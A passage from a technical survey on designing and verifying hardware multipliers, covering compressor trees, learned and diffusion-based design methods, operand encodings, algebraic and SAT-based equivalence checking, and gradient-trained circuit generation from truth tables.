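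A full adder counts the 1s among its three inputs and writes the count as a two-digit binary number, so a + b + c = 2 × carry + sum. The carry moves to a column where a 1 has twice the value, so the two output bits have the same total value as the three input bits. For a half adder, a + b = 2 × carry + sum. In the table, the partial products add up to 143, and so do the bits in each later row. In general, the partial products add up to a × b and no compressor changes the total, so the last two rows also add up to a × b. This holds for any width and any choice of which bits to combine. Signed and Booth-encoded designs discard carries beyond the top column, so the total is right only up to a multiple of 2^(2N), which is enough for a 2N-bit output.

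A tree is legal if every compressor receives all its inputs, each bit goes to exactly one place, and no column ends with more than two bits. If a column holds V bits before a stage and the stage places F full adders and H half adders there, 3F + 2H must not exceed V. The column then holds V − 2F − H bits after the stage, plus one carry for each compressor the stage places in the column to its right.

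Legal trees for the same multiplier differ in the adders they use and the number of bits they leave for the final adder. The tree in the table uses five full adders and one half adder, and leaves 11 bits. Another tree uses three full adders and three half adders, and leaves 13 bits. Its first stage has half adders in columns 3 and 4, and its second has a half adder in column 2 and full adders in columns 3, 4 and 5. Both trees take two stages. The second tree follows a rule that Dadda published in 1965, which is to compress as little as possible at each stage, while Wallace's 1964 rule is to compress as much as possible. A great many other trees follow neither rule. *RL-MUL 2.0*, by Zuo, Zhu and colleagues, puts the number of designs at about 10^9 for 8-bit multipliers and 10^23 for 16-bit ones.

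### Reinforcement learning on column counts

RL-MUL 2.0 comes from the group that built PrefixAgent and extends a system the group published in 2023. It describes a compressor tree by the number of full adders and the number of half adders in each column. A fixed procedure then assigns the compressors to stages, working from the lowest column up and placing full adders first. In each column, the agent can add a half adder, remove one, replace a half adder with a full adder, or do the reverse. A mask blocks any move that would leave the column with no bits or with three.

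Every compressor sends one carry to the left, so adding or removing a compressor can leave the next column with the wrong number of bits. Suppose the agent adds a half adder in column 4 of the tree in the table. Column 4 now ends with one bit, but column 5 receives an extra carry and ends with three. The legalization step moves left from the changed column, repairing each column until it finds one that needs no repair. Here it adds a full adder in column 5, which raises column 6 to three bits, then adds another in column 6 and stops at column 7, which receives a single carry. The new tree is larger, and only column 1 still holds two bits.

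The reward is the reduction in a weighted sum of area and delay, which a synthesis tool measures under several delay targets. The 2023 version used a deep Q-network. The newer version trains on four synthesis environments in parallel and rules out moves that add too many stages, because 8-bit trees with more stages tended to be larger and slower.

Zuo and colleagues report up to 10.0% less area and 12.5% less delay, but their measurements give slightly smaller reductions. Their smallest 8-bit multiplier is 9.1% smaller than a Wallace tree (388 µm² against 427 µm²), and the largest reduction in delay is 11.1%. The published percentages match the difference divided by the new value instead of the old one. Compared with simulated annealing, the 8-bit area reduction falls to 2.3%, while the delay reduction stays at 11%. When the group synthesized the designs again with a commercial tool, the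 advantage over the Wallace tree shrank to between 3% and 5% on both measures, apparently because a good commercial tool recovers part of what a better tree provides.

Zuo and colleagues also checked their multipliers for correctness by converting each design's source code into an AIG and using ABC's equivalence checker to compare it with a trusted multiplier.

### Genetic search, and an objection to the reward

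Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Circuits Optimization via Model-Based Circuit Genetic Evolution*, argue that reinforcement learning pursues the wrong goal here. RL-MUL and PrefixRL both reward each fall in cost and discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. If f(s) is the cost of design s, the total reward along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … simplifies to

f(s₀) − (1 − γ)[f(s₁) + γf(s₂) + γ²f(s₃) + …].

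The agent therefore minimizes a weighted average of the costs of all the designs it visits, while a designer wants only the single best one. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one path has a total reward of 1.13 and a lowest cost of 7, and another has a total reward of −0.31 but reaches a cost of 3. Training favours the first path. Wang and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy, if it may stop at any design, stops at a local optimum, a design that no single move improves. There are many local optima because a small change to a tree can greatly change the synthesis tool's result. The objection is mathematically sound but weaker in practice, since a search program can save the best design it visits even if training did not aim for it.

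MUTE uses the same grid of counts as RL-MUL but treats each count as a gene. It combines two good trees by exchanging single counts, whole columns or blocks of neighbouring columns. These exchanges move the search much further from its starting point than one local change does. A neural network predicts the area and delay of the offspring, so the synthesis tool runs only on the promising ones. An exchange can leave the wrong number of carries where columns from different parents meet, and the invariant applies to a child only if its columns satisfy the legality conditions.

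Wang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 38% in hypervolume, the size of the region between a Pareto front and a fixed reference point. The percentage depends on where the reference point lies and can't be converted into a percentage of area or delay. The comparison also doesn't cleanly test evolution against reinforcement learning, because MUTE uses a reinforcement learning agent to produce its first population.

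### Treating the wiring as a neural network

DOMAC takes the number of compressors in each column and stage from a Wallace or Dadda tree. It then optimizes which bit goes to which compressor input and which of several library cells implements each compressor, neither of which is determined by the compressor counts that RL-MUL optimizes. The wiring affects delay because a full adder's inputs are not equally fast. When the sum is computed as (a XOR b) XOR c, a signal at a or b passes through two XOR gates and a signal at c through only one, so a late bit should go to c.

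These choices are discrete, and DOMAC replaces each with probabilities. A bit might go to the first input with probability 0.7 and to the second with 0.3. The program then calculates an expected arrival time for every signal from the cell library's timing tables, with a smooth formula in place of the maximum. The calculation resembles a pass through a neural network, with the wiring probabilities as weights, the cell delays as biases and the arrival times as activations. DOMAC is written in PyTorch and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent over 300 iterations. Its objective combines the worst violation of the timing target, the sum of all violations and the expected area, and penalties push the probabilities towards 0 or 1.

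The penalties do not guarantee a usable circuit, because the same input could still be the most probable choice for two bits. DOMAC therefore ends by using the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one wiring with the highest total probability. This wiring uses every bit exactly once, so the invariant holds even if the optimization went poorly. Xue and colleagues note that permuting inputs within a column cannot change the result, and report no functional check of the finished circuits.

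In tests with Synopsys's synthesis tool, DOMAC's multipliers had up to 6.5% less delay and up to 25% less area than those in Synopsys's commercial DesignWare library. Each run took less than 30 minutes. DOMAC's multiply-accumulate units were smaller only at lower speeds, and were competitive at high speed.

### Drawing trees with a diffusion model

Xue, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AC-Refiner*, represent a tree as an image that records how many full and half adders each column has at each stage, making it more detailed than RL-MUL's counts. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to turn random noise into trees step by step. Its training set had about 15,000 trees, mostly variations on classic designs. A second network, trained on 1,000 synthesized examples, predicts a weighted sum of area and delay, and its gradient steers each step towards a target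 value of that sum.

Strong steering can ruin the tree, so AC-Refiner adds some noise back after each step and repeats the step 25 times, which keeps the result close to the trees the model was trained on. A legalization procedure then fixes the remaining errors. It lists every column where the compressors need more bits than are available or where more than two bits remain at the end, and makes the local change that leaves the fewest errors. At 64 bits, trees from the unsteered model needed 103 repairs on average, and steered trees with the repeated steps needed seven. A variational autoencoder, which had worked for adders in CircuitVAE, needed 3,757 repairs at 16 bits and produced no repairable trees at 32 bits, probably because a compressor tree must meet stricter constraints than a prefix graph. AC-Refiner then designs the final adder in the same way, using PrefixRL's repair step.

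With 3,000 synthesis runs, AC-Refiner cut delay by up to 15% and area by up to 10% compared with the tree search of Lai and colleagues. Xue and colleagues also built multiplier arrays like those in AI accelerators, using trees from five methods. The table shows the fastest array from each method. GOMIL is an earlier program that minimizes area by integer programming, and RL-MUL refers to the 2023 version.

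| Method | 8-bit delay (ns) | 8-bit area (µm²) | 16-bit delay (ns) | 16-bit area (µm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace tree | 1.049 | 18,896 | 1.416 | 60,672 |
| GOMIL | 1.110 | 20,384 | 1.556 | 58,864 |
| RL-MUL | 0.975 | 18,592 | 1.350 | 56,176 |
| Lai and colleagues | 0.935 | 19,440 | 1.331 | 60,832 |
| AC-Refiner | 0.932 | 19,376 | 1.272 | 55,488 |

At 16 bits, AC-Refiner's array is the fastest and smallest. At 8 bits, it is only 0.4% faster and 0.3% smaller than that of Lai and colleagues, while RL-MUL's is slower but 4% smaller than AC-Refiner's. GOMIL's arrays are slower than the Wallace arrays at both widths, but they were faster in the RL-MUL 2.0 experiments, which used the same cell library and also used OpenROAD. Since the two groups' results rank the older methods differently, a difference of a few percent between newer methods in separate papers is weak evidence that one is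 better.

Xue and colleagues verified the Verilog code of every multiplier, including their competitors', with RevSCA-2.0, a program for proving multipliers correct. This check and the one for RL-MUL 2.0 both cover the code before synthesis, so neither would catch an error that the synthesis tool introduced.

### A generator without learning

*A Compression Tree Generation Method for High Performance VLSI Datapaths* (Giacomotto, 2026) describes a generator that uses no learning. The generator takes a list of bits, each with its column and arrival time. It follows Dadda's rule, uses only full adders and sends late bits to the fast inputs. For Booth multipliers from 11 to 64 bits, it produces trees with less modelled delay and 8% to 25% less estimated logic than Wallace-style trees.

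These numbers cannot be used to rank Giacomotto's trees against the four learned or gradient-based methods, because he did not synthesize the trees and expects far smaller benefits after a production design flow. His result still suggests caution about gains over a Wallace tree, such as those of RL-MUL 2.0, because a fixed rule may achieve part of them. DOMAC's comparison is stronger in this respect because it includes Dadda trees and a commercial library.

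Giacomotto also notes that reordering the bits in a column can make equivalence checking harder, because it changes the functions that the tree's internal signals compute, even though the final product stays the same. In the example, column 3 starts with the bits 1, 0, 1 and 1. A full adder that takes the three 1s leaves a sum of 1 and a waiting 0, while one that takes 1, 0 and 1 leaves a sum of 0 and a waiting 1. SAT sweeping depends on equal internal signals, and Giacomotto warns that the engines in synthesis tools may be unable to prove two differently ordered trees equivalent.

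### Changing the encoding of the operands

Two projects at Huawei changed how the operands are encoded in bits, which changes what counts as a correct multiplier. Chips usually store signed integers in two's complement, where 1 is 0001 and −1 is 1111 in four bits. Sign-magnitude uses one bit for the sign and the rest for the size, so −1 is 1001. Going from 1 to −1 flips three bits in two's complement and one in sign-magnitude. Each flip uses energy, and the numbers in neural networks cluster around zero.

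In *Explicit Sign-Magnitude Encoders Enable Power-Efficient Multipliers*, Arnold, Bouvier and colleagues (2025) split a 4-bit multiplier into encoders, which convert the operands to sign-magnitude, and a core that multiplies them. Four bits of two's complement cover −8 to 7, but plain sign-magnitude covers only −7 to 7, and the designs differ in how they treat −8. The table gives their switching, which is the average number of signal flips per cycle, weighted by the transistors each signal drives, for inputs from a normal distribution with standard deviation 3. The agreement counts follow from the designs' definitions.

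| Design | Treatment of operands | Input pairs on which it agrees with A | Switching | Transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | two's complement throughout | reference | 336 | 420 |
| B | sign-magnitude core, spare code 1000 means −8 | all 256 | 293 | 462 |
| C | sign-magnitude core, −8 becomes −7 | 227 | 247 | 374 |
| D | sign-magnitude core, −8 never occurs | the 225 pairs without −8 | 224 | 338 |
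| E | sign-magnitude inputs and output | the same 225, after decoding | 106 | 204 |

Only B can replace A in any chip, but it saves the least. Arnold and colleagues state that C is not numerically equivalent to the baseline. It is wrong on 29 input pairs, those in which one operand is −8 and the other is not 0. For example, it returns −7 for −8 × 1. An equivalence check would reject C, although its designers intended the difference.

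D and E are correct under conditions that a plain miter does not include. A miter for D has to exclude every input pair that contains −8, and some other part of the chip has to ensure that −8 never arrives, for example by restricting a neural network's weights to the range −7 to 7. A miter that gave the same bits to A and E would be meaningless, since 1111 is −1 for A and −7 for E. Equivalence here has to mean that, for every pair of operands that can occur, the output, read in its own encoding, equals the product of the two inputs, read in theirs. To test this, a checker needs the input and output encodings and the list of allowed inputs.

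Arnold and colleagues verified each block's Verilog description on all its valid inputs, which is easy with at most 256 pairs. The savings they report are less certain, because B's advantage in switching fell from 12.9% to 5% when they put more effort into optimizing both A and B. They also did no layout or timing analysis, and B's longest path has 17 cells, compared with 12 for A.

*GENIAL* (Bouvier, Amaudruz and colleagues, 2025) searches for an encoding that would save even more. There are 16! ways, about 2.1 × 10^13, to assign sixteen 4-bit codes to the numbers from −8 to 7. A transformer learns to predict a multiplier's switching from its encoding. The program then freezes the network and changes the encoding by gradient descent to lower the predicted switching. A legal encoding uses every code exactly once, so a final step gives each unfinished row of the encoding table the nearest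 unused code. The output stays in two's complement.

For each encoding, GENIAL writes the multiplier as a complete truth table, and the synthesis tool chooses the gates. The table is correct if the program fills it in correctly, but Bouvier and colleagues report no functional check of the synthesized circuits. Because each encoding has its own truth table, GENIAL multipliers with different encodings are not interchangeable.

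The best new encoding reduced switching by 18%, from 321 to 263, compared with a two's complement multiplier that GENIAL's own flow had built from a truth table. Compared with a handmade two's complement multiplier, which reached 286, the saving was 8%. Extended sign-magnitude, the encoding in design B, reached 235, which was better than the new encoding. Each operand also needs an encoder, which adds 38 to the switching. If every multiplication needed two fresh conversions, the total would be about 340, more than either two's complement version. Bouvier and colleagues argue that an accelerator can convert an operand once and use it many times, or store a network's weights in the new encoding from the start. By their numbers, each operand would need at least four uses to beat the handmade multiplier.

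## Proving an optimized multiplier correct

The correctness checks on the RL-MUL 2.0 and AC-Refiner multipliers covered only the source code. Chip designers also have to check the synthesized netlist, because synthesis restructures the gates. This check is routine for most circuits, but it can run for many hours without a result on multipliers, so researchers have developed separate methods for them.

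### Why sweeping finds little to merge

SAT sweeping works well on adders because two adders with quite different gates usually contain the same carries. In a multiplier, several carries pass between neighbouring columns. The inputs determine how many of them are 1, but which ones are 1 also depends on how the compressor tree is wired, so two correct multipliers may not contain the same carries.

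Column 3 of the 4 × 4 multiplier in the previous section holds four partial products, p, q, r and s. One tree might put p, q and r into a full adder and then add s to the sum bit with a half adder. Another might start with q, r and s and add p last. If p = q = 1 and r = s = 0, the first tree's carries are 1 and 0, and the second tree's are 0 and 1. Both trees always produce the same sum bit in column 3, but no carry in the first tree matches a carry in the second on every input. The adders in column 4 therefore receive different bits, and the trees differ further in later columns. A sweeping program has few equal pairs of signals to merge between the partial products and the outputs.

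The solver must then handle a large miter full of XOR gates, which are hard for it. Setting one input of an AND gate to 0 forces the output to 0, but setting one input of an XOR gate does not determine the output, so each value the solver tries fixes few others. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern solvers cannot prove the middle outputs of two 16-bit multipliers equal in 12 hours. Exact simulation, which checks every input combination, does it in four minutes, but it stores 2^N bits per signal for N inputs, or half a gigabyte per signal at 32 inputs.

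Chen and colleagues built a checker that chooses between SAT solving and exact simulation for each pair of signals, according to the density of XOR chains behind the pair. On one industrial circuit, a SAT solver timed out after an hour on ten internal pairs, each of which exact simulation proved in 132 seconds or less. Exact simulation failed on 16 other pairs that the SAT solver proved in under a hundredth of a second. On 50 industrial circuits, the combined checker proved 23 more than ABC's checker. Neither engine is likely to prove two 64-bit multipliers with different trees equivalent, because their middle outputs depend on up to 128 inputs and their XOR chains are longer still.

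### Gates as polynomials

Verification researchers get further with multipliers by treating signals as numbers, a method called symbolic computer algebra. Each gate becomes a polynomial over the integers that gives the right output whenever the inputs are 0 or 1:

- NOT x = 1 − x
- x AND y = xy
- x OR y = x + y − xy
- x XOR y = x + y − 2xy

Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the program may also replace x² with x. For a half adder with inputs a and b, the carry is ab and the sum bit is a + b − 2ab. These gate formulas give 2 × carry + sum = a + b, which is the conservation law of the previous section.

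To check a whole multiplier, the program starts with the value of the output bits minus the product of the inputs. The circuit is correct if this expression, called the specification, equals zero for every input. The program replaces each output with the polynomial of the gate that produces it, then does the same for that gate's inputs, until only the circuit's own inputs remain.

A 2-bit multiplier is small enough to work through. Its partial products are a₀b₀, u = a₁b₀, v = a₀b₁ and w = a₁b₁. Output s₀ is simply a₀b₀. One half adder adds u and v, which gives output s₁ and a carry c. Another adds w and c, which gives outputs s₂ and s₃. The specification is

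8s₃ + 4s₂ + 2s₁ + s₀ − (2a₁ + a₀)(2b₁ + b₀).

The law for the last half adder is 2s₃ + s₂ = w + c, so the first two terms become 4w + 4c. The law for the other half adder is 2c + s₁ = u + v, so 4c + 2s₁ becomes 2u + 2v. This leaves 4w + 2u + 2v + s₀ minus the product. In terms of the inputs, this is 4a₁b₁ + 2a₁b₀ + 2a₀b₁ + a₀b₀ minus the same four terms, which is zero.

Suppose a fault turns the first half adder's AND gate into an OR gate, so that c = u + v − uv. Then 4c + 2s₁ equals 6u + 6v − 8uv, and the final remainder is 4u + 4v − 8uv. This remainder gives the circuit's error as a formula in the inputs. For 2 × 1, u is 1 and v is 0, so the error is 4 and the circuit outputs 6 instead of 2.

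The check is exact because each function of 0-1 inputs has only one polynomial without squared variables. A nonzero remainder therefore always means that the circuit gives a wrong output for at least one input. The method needs no reference circuit, since the specification is multiplication itself.

### Why the polynomials grow

The short calculation above depended on replacing both outputs of a half adder at once. Taken separately, the outputs of a full adder are

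sum = x + y + z − 2xy − 2xz − 2yz + 4xyz
carry = xy + xz + yz − 2xyz.

The sum and carry together have 11 terms, but 2 × carry + sum simplifies to x + y + z. If a program replaces the sum bit long before the carry, it has to keep all seven terms of the sum in the meantime, and each expands into more terms as the program replaces x, y and z. The XOR of n signals has 2^n − 1 terms, which is over a million for 20 signals. Hofstadler, Kaufmann and Chen (2026) note in *Avoiding Big Integers* that intermediate results often reach millions of terms, even when the final answer is zero.

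Some of these terms are always zero. The carry and sum bits of a half adder with inputs a and b are never both 1, so their product is zero: ab(a + b − 2ab) = ab + ab − 2ab = 0. But if the two signals meet again later in the circuit, the program may multiply them as plain variables long before it replaces them with polynomials in a and b. Until then it keeps the product, which generates more terms. Researchers call these products vanishing monomials. RevSCA-2.0, which Xue and colleagues used on AC-Refiner's multipliers, looks for half adders beforehand so that it can delete such products early.

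Other programs control the growth directly. DynPhaseOrderOpt tries a replacement, measures the result and undoes the step if the polynomial has grown too much. It also switches a variable x to 1 − x when that shortens the expression. This helps especially with OR gates. The OR of 20 signals has over a million terms, but written with the inverted signals, it is 1 minus a single product.

### How optimization hides the adders

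All these programs work best when they can find the adders, and logic optimization tends to destroy them. Suppose a half adder's carry ab feeds only an AND gate whose other input is d, and another part of the circuit already computes bd. The synthesis tool can compute a(bd) instead of (ab)d and save a gate. Afterwards no signal in the netlist equals ab, so the conservation law has no carry to apply to. Optimization makes many such changes without changing the outputs.

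In a small example from *BoolE* (Yin, Song and colleagues, 2025), a 3-bit multiplier contained three full adders before a tool mapped it to the cells of a 7-nanometre library. Afterwards ABC found only one, and only by allowing for inverted signals, which is too loose a match for a proof. BoolE applies fewer than 200 rewriting rules to the netlist, keeps all the equivalent forms in one graph, and picks the form with the most exact full adders. In the example, it recovered one exact adder that ABC had missed. In a 128-bit multiplier with at most 16,128 full adders, BoolE found 14,713 and ABC found 10,942, but only 3,418 of BoolE's were exact. The recovered adders still made RevSCA-2.0 more than ten thousand times as fast in a case study.

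A test by Li, Li and Xu (2026), in *Arisca*, shows most clearly that optimization makes multipliers harder to prove correct. They ran four algebraic programs on 310 multipliers of 64 bits, first as a generator produced them and then after two standard ABC optimization scripts, resyn3 and dc2. Each program had 10,000 seconds and 32 gigabytes of memory per circuit. The table gives the number of multipliers each program proved correct.

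| Program | As generated | After resyn3 | After dc2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arisca | 310 | 277 | 222 |
| DynPhaseOrderOpt | 299 | 272 | 222 |
| RevSCA-2.0 | 245 | 216 | 170 |
| AMulet 2.2 | 243 | 23 | 7 |

AMulet recognizes the final adder by its structure, replaces it with a simple one and uses a SAT solver to prove the replacement correct. This works on unoptimized multipliers but almost never on optimized ones, where the adder no longer has a clear boundary. Arisca runs several configurations in parallel until one finishes. On the 310 unoptimized circuits it needed seven configurations, each of which was the fastest on between 10 and 82 circuits. After optimization with dc2, it failed to prove 88 circuits, although all of them multiply correctly.

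Li and colleagues also found that RevSCA-2.0 reported some correct multipliers as faulty, because its search for adders can change the circuit's function. AMulet occasionally does the same because it replaces the final adder incorrectly. The reported errors were false alarms, which waste engineers' time but don't let faulty chips through. A program that alters a circuit before proving it correct could in principle also accept a faulty one, which is one reason to require a proof that a separate program can check.

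Hofstadler and colleagues' program, TalisMan2.0, avoids products of signals where it can by looking for linear relations such as 2 × carry + sum = x + y + z, which cannot raise the polynomial's degree. Where it finds no ready-made adder, it takes a piece of the circuit, samples valid signal values, and solves linear equations to find a candidate relation that fits them all. A SAT solver then checks the candidate, and any counterexample joins the samples for the next attempt. If the search takes too much computation, the program goes back to replacing gates one by one. To avoid very large numbers, it calculates modulo several small primes. A specification value that is divisible by all the primes is divisible by their product, so if it is also smaller than the product in absolute value, it must be zero.

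TalisMan2.0 was the only program compared that proved all 207 test multipliers within 300 seconds each. With either its linear or its nonlinear stage switched off, it proved at most 98. But only 15 of the 207 were optimized circuits, and all 15 came from one simple design with an array of adders and a ripple-carry final stage. DynPhaseOrderOpt also proved those 15. The result is weak evidence of how TalisMan2.0 would perform on the optimized circuits that Arisca failed to prove, which came from a much wider range of designs.

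### ReVEAL guesses the original design

*ReVEAL*, published in December 2025, describes a program that predicts which textbook design an optimized multiplier started from, then uses SAT sweeping to compare the multiplier with that design. If the prediction is right, the two circuits share many signals that sweeping can merge.

The template library is built once. Two generators produce 64 multipliers for each width, covering combinations of partial-product scheme, compressor tree and final adder. AMulet, which works well on clean circuits like these, proves each one correct by algebra, and the proven circuits become the templates.

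Given an optimized netlist, ReVEAL first checks for Booth encoding by applying a fixed rule to the signals that depend on exactly two inputs. It then extracts two small pieces of the circuit, one to identify the compressor tree and the other to identify the final adder. The first contains the gates behind the eight lowest outputs, where the final adder does little. The second contains the gates just behind the highest outputs, to a depth of 19 levels for a 128-bit multiplier.

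A graph neural network classifies the tree and the final adder. Each gate starts with a list of numbers that describe its type, its inverted inputs and whether it belongs to a recognisable adder. Over three rounds, the network updates each gate's list using the lists of the gates connected to its inputs and output. It then averages the lists and chooses among five kinds of tree and nine kinds of final adder. The network was trained in under 11 minutes on multipliers of 32 to 60 bits and tested on multipliers of 64, 128 and 256 bits. It identified the tree every time. Its first choice of final adder was correct in 85% of cases, and the correct adder was among its top three choices in 98%. ReVEAL therefore compares the circuit with templates for all three choices in parallel, using three different checkers, and stops at the first verdict.

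A faulty multiplier cannot pass even if the network chooses the wrong template. Accepting a netlist requires proofs that the template multiplies correctly and that the netlist is equivalent to it. The first proof holds for every template in the library, so a faulty netlist differs from each template on some input, and no sound checker can prove them equivalent. The network's choice affects only how long the proofs take.

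The choice of template can greatly affect the run time. The developers compared a 64-bit multiplier that has a Brent-Kung final adder with templates that differ only in the final adder. The run took 3 seconds with the matching template or a ripple-carry adder, 232 seconds with a Kogge-Stone adder, and 5,083 seconds with a carry look-ahead adder. Three runs with the wrong compressor tree hit the time limit.

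The next table gives the times, in seconds, for 28 of the 128-bit multipliers after resyn3. None of them uses Booth encoding.

| Final adder | Array | Counter-based Wallace tree | Dadda tree | Wallace tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial prefix | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ripple-carry | 5 | 28 | 1 | 41 |
| Carry-skip | 6 | 37 | 28 | 59 |
| Brent-Kung | 44 | 115 | 39 | 5 |
| Ladner-Fischer | 462 | 117 | 72 | 78 |
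| Kogge-Stone | 1,257 | 240 | 123 | 111 |
| Carry look-ahead | 4,948 | 3,524 | 2,450 | 1,021 |

The final adder affects the run time more than the tree does. Carry look-ahead is the slowest in every column, and its combination with an array was the only one of the 64 designs to exceed the one-hour limit. The algebraic programs also have difficulty with carry look-ahead adders, which appeared in 14 of the 19 unoptimized multipliers on which DynPhaseOrderOpt failed in tests by Hofstadler and colleagues. Booth encoding also slows ReVEAL down. Multipliers with a Booth encoder and a parallel prefix adder took 83 to 965 seconds, compared with 5 to 276 seconds for their counterparts without Booth encoding.

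With a limit of an hour and 8 gigabytes of memory per circuit, ReVEAL proved all 64 of the 128-bit multipliers optimized with dc2 and 63 of those optimized with resyn3. DynPhaseOrderOpt proved 39 after dc2 and 45 after resyn3, RevSCA-2.0 proved 26 and 44, and AMulet proved 3 and 8. ReVEAL took 174 seconds on average, compared with 936 for DynPhaseOrderOpt, and used about a twentieth of the memory. These averages give a speedup of 5.4, though the paper's list of contributions gives 4.9. On eight circuits optimized with a much longer script, ReVEAL took 556 seconds in total, compared with 7,452 for RefSCAT, a program that rebuilds a reference from the adders it can still find. The RefSCAT times come from its own paper, so the two programs probably ran on different machines.

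The comparison favours ReVEAL because the test circuits came from the same generators as the library, so the right template always existed. A tree designed by RL-MUL or AC-Refiner follows neither Wallace's rule nor Dadda's, and the library has no template for it. ReVEAL handles a wrong tree worse than any other mistake, so it might well fail on the multipliers that learning systems produce. The developers also tested faulty multipliers, which the checker rejected in 0.05 seconds on average. However, they kept only faults that random simulation could detect, so the test doesn't show how the checker handles faults that simulation misses.

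### Proofs at Arm

Companies that design their own multipliers have the source code, so they can work with the adders while these are still identifiable. *On Automating Proofs of Multiplier Adder Trees using the RTL Books* (Manjrekar, 2025) describes the practice at the processor designer Arm. Engineers write a model of the circuit in RAC, a restricted form of C++. An industrial equivalence checker proves that the model matches the RTL code. Another program translates the model into the language of the theorem prover ACL2, which the engineers use to prove that the model computes the right mathematical result.

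The engineers have to choose how closely the model follows the hardware. If the model simply uses a single multiply operation, the ACL2 proof is trivial, but the equivalence checker has to do the hard part, proving that the optimized circuit multiplies correctly. If the model copies the hardware's compressor tree step by step, the equivalence check is quick, but someone has to write a difficult ACL2 proof that the model multiplies correctly.

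Manjrekar automated most of that proof with a program called ctv-cp. Its central step uses a theorem already in ACL2: if s is the XOR of three integers x, y and z, and c is their bitwise majority, then s + 2c = x + y + z. The program starts at the end of the tree and writes the last two rows as a list of bits, each with its column. Wherever the list contains a compressor's sum bit in column k and the same compressor's carry in column k + 1, the program replaces both with the compressor's three inputs in column k. Then it looks up how the model computes those inputs and repeats the step. When it reaches the partial products, the list should contain each of their bits once, in the right column.

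This is the algebraic method again, but the polynomials do not grow, because the model still shows which sum and carry belong together. For 64 × 64-bit Dadda and Wallace trees, ctv-cp finishes in under a second. Manjrekar proved the program correct in ACL2, so a bug in it cannot produce a false theorem, and it stops with an error if it reaches an expression it cannot interpret. He calls the program experimental, and it covers only the compressor tree and the final addition, so engineers still have to prove separately that the partial products add up to the product. An existing tool, VeSCMul, automates both proofs but does not work with the library of definitions that Arm's translator uses.

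These proofs concern the RTL code. The synthesized netlist still needs a check of its own against that code.

### When the check does not finish

SAT solving alone still handles only small multipliers. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* includes a set of problems that mostly compare 16-bit multipliers. A standard solver settled none of the four validation problems, and neither did three solvers specialised for the set, even though one of them searches for partial products and compressors inside the formula. The algebraic programs and ReVEAL can verify 128-bit multipliers, but they can still fail on designs that use carry look-ahead adders or have been aggressively optimized.

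A designer who runs the synthesis can avoid much of the trouble by keeping the unoptimized netlist. It still contains its adders, so an algebraic program can prove it correct. Sweeping can then compare it with the optimized version, which is derived from the same tree. ReVEAL reports this comparison for 64 multipliers, each 64 bits wide. ABC's newer sweeping program proved every optimized circuit equivalent to its original, in 8.5 seconds on average after dc2 and 6.8 after resyn3. Kissat also proved all of them equivalent, but took 97 and 187 seconds.

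The same approach should work for a learned multiplier, because the generator that turns the tree into gates supplies the unoptimized netlist, so the design doesn't have to be in a library. If a long optimization leaves the first and last netlists with too little in common to compare easily, the designer can save the netlist after each step and compare it with the previous one. These proofs are easier, and together they show that the first and last netlists are equivalent.

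Circuits without such a history are harder to check, for example a netlist from another company or from a search program that edits gates directly. The designer can give the check more time or try more engines and configurations, as Arisca does. If no engine returns a verdict, the circuit may be correct or faulty, and random tests are not enough to justify using it. The remaining option is to give up part of the gain and accept a somewhat larger multiplier that can be proved correct. The designer can do this by running a gentler optimization or by preventing the synthesis tool from moving logic across the edges of the adders.

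## Neural networks and language models that generate circuits from truth tables

The learned adders and multipliers in earlier sections belong to known circuit families, and a search or repair step keeps them within those families. Other researchers drop this restriction and have a model generate a whole circuit from a truth table. The model can find structures that no engineer has catalogued, but most of the circuits it could produce compute the wrong function.

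Accuracy that would be excellent in other machine learning tasks is not enough for circuit generation. On a function with 16 inputs, a circuit that is right on 99.99% of the rows is still wrong on six or seven of the 65,536. A thousand random tests would miss all of them about 90% of the time. Exhaustive simulation finds them almost immediately at this size, so the hard part is correcting the circuit without adding back the gates the model saved.

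### Training a circuit by gradient descent

DOMAC replaced the discrete wiring choices in a multiplier with continuous ones so that gradient descent could adjust them. *Towards Next-Generation Logic Synthesis* (Wang, Wang et al., NeurIPS 2024) does this for every signal and wire in a circuit, using a method called T-Net. A NAND gate with inputs x and y becomes the formula 1 − xy, and each gate input becomes a weighted average of all the signals in earlier layers. T-Net trains these weights on every row of the truth table, so it doesn't have to generalize to unseen cases. After training, it keeps only the wire with the largest weight at each gate input and restores the ordinary gates.

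The full adder's carry shows how rounding can introduce errors. Suppose an output averages the inputs a, b and c with weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and values above 0.5 count as 1. Any two 1s give at least 0.6 and a single 1 gives at most 0.4, so the output equals the carry in all eight rows of the truth table. Rounding the weights keeps only the wire from a, which is wrong on 011 and 100. To narrow the gap between the outputs before and after rounding, Wang and colleagues lower a temperature parameter from 1 to 0.5 as accuracy rises, which pushes the weights towards 0 and 1. The weights in the example would become about 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26, which still give the carry before rounding and still round to a.

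Google DeepMind had already used a similar method. Its *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) describes "circuit neural networks", whose edges become wires and whose nodes become logic gates. DeepMind followed them with simulated annealing and won a 2023 contest for small circuits. It had not formally published the method, so Wang and colleagues wrote their own version as a baseline, which produced exact circuits for only two of 18 test functions. This result is weak evidence about DeepMind's own system, whose contest entries also had three weeks of further optimization.

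Wang and colleagues traced the baseline's failures to several causes. Its outputs tended to connect to gates near the inputs, because short paths reduce the error fastest early in training. In one network, about two thirds of the gates were left unused. Different random starting weights could change the accuracy by up to 14.5%. Some rows of the truth table were also much harder to learn than others. Most were correct within 10,000 training steps, but a few were still wrong after 100,000.

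T-Net therefore discourages long jumps between layers and makes the network wide near the inputs and narrow near the outputs, like most circuits that conventional tools build. It also gives bits with larger errors more influence on training. A bit that is off by 0.9 has a weight of 3.3, and one off by 0.05 has a weight of 0.6.

For large functions, T-Net first splits the truth table. Fixing one input at 0 and then at 1 gives two tables of half the length, which T-Net treats as one table with twice as many outputs. A selector of three AND gates can later choose between the two outputs in each pair. On one function with 12 inputs and three outputs, fixing two inputs in this way cut the training time from 29 hours to 14, the circuit from 613 gates to 374, and the wrong output bits from 49 to none.

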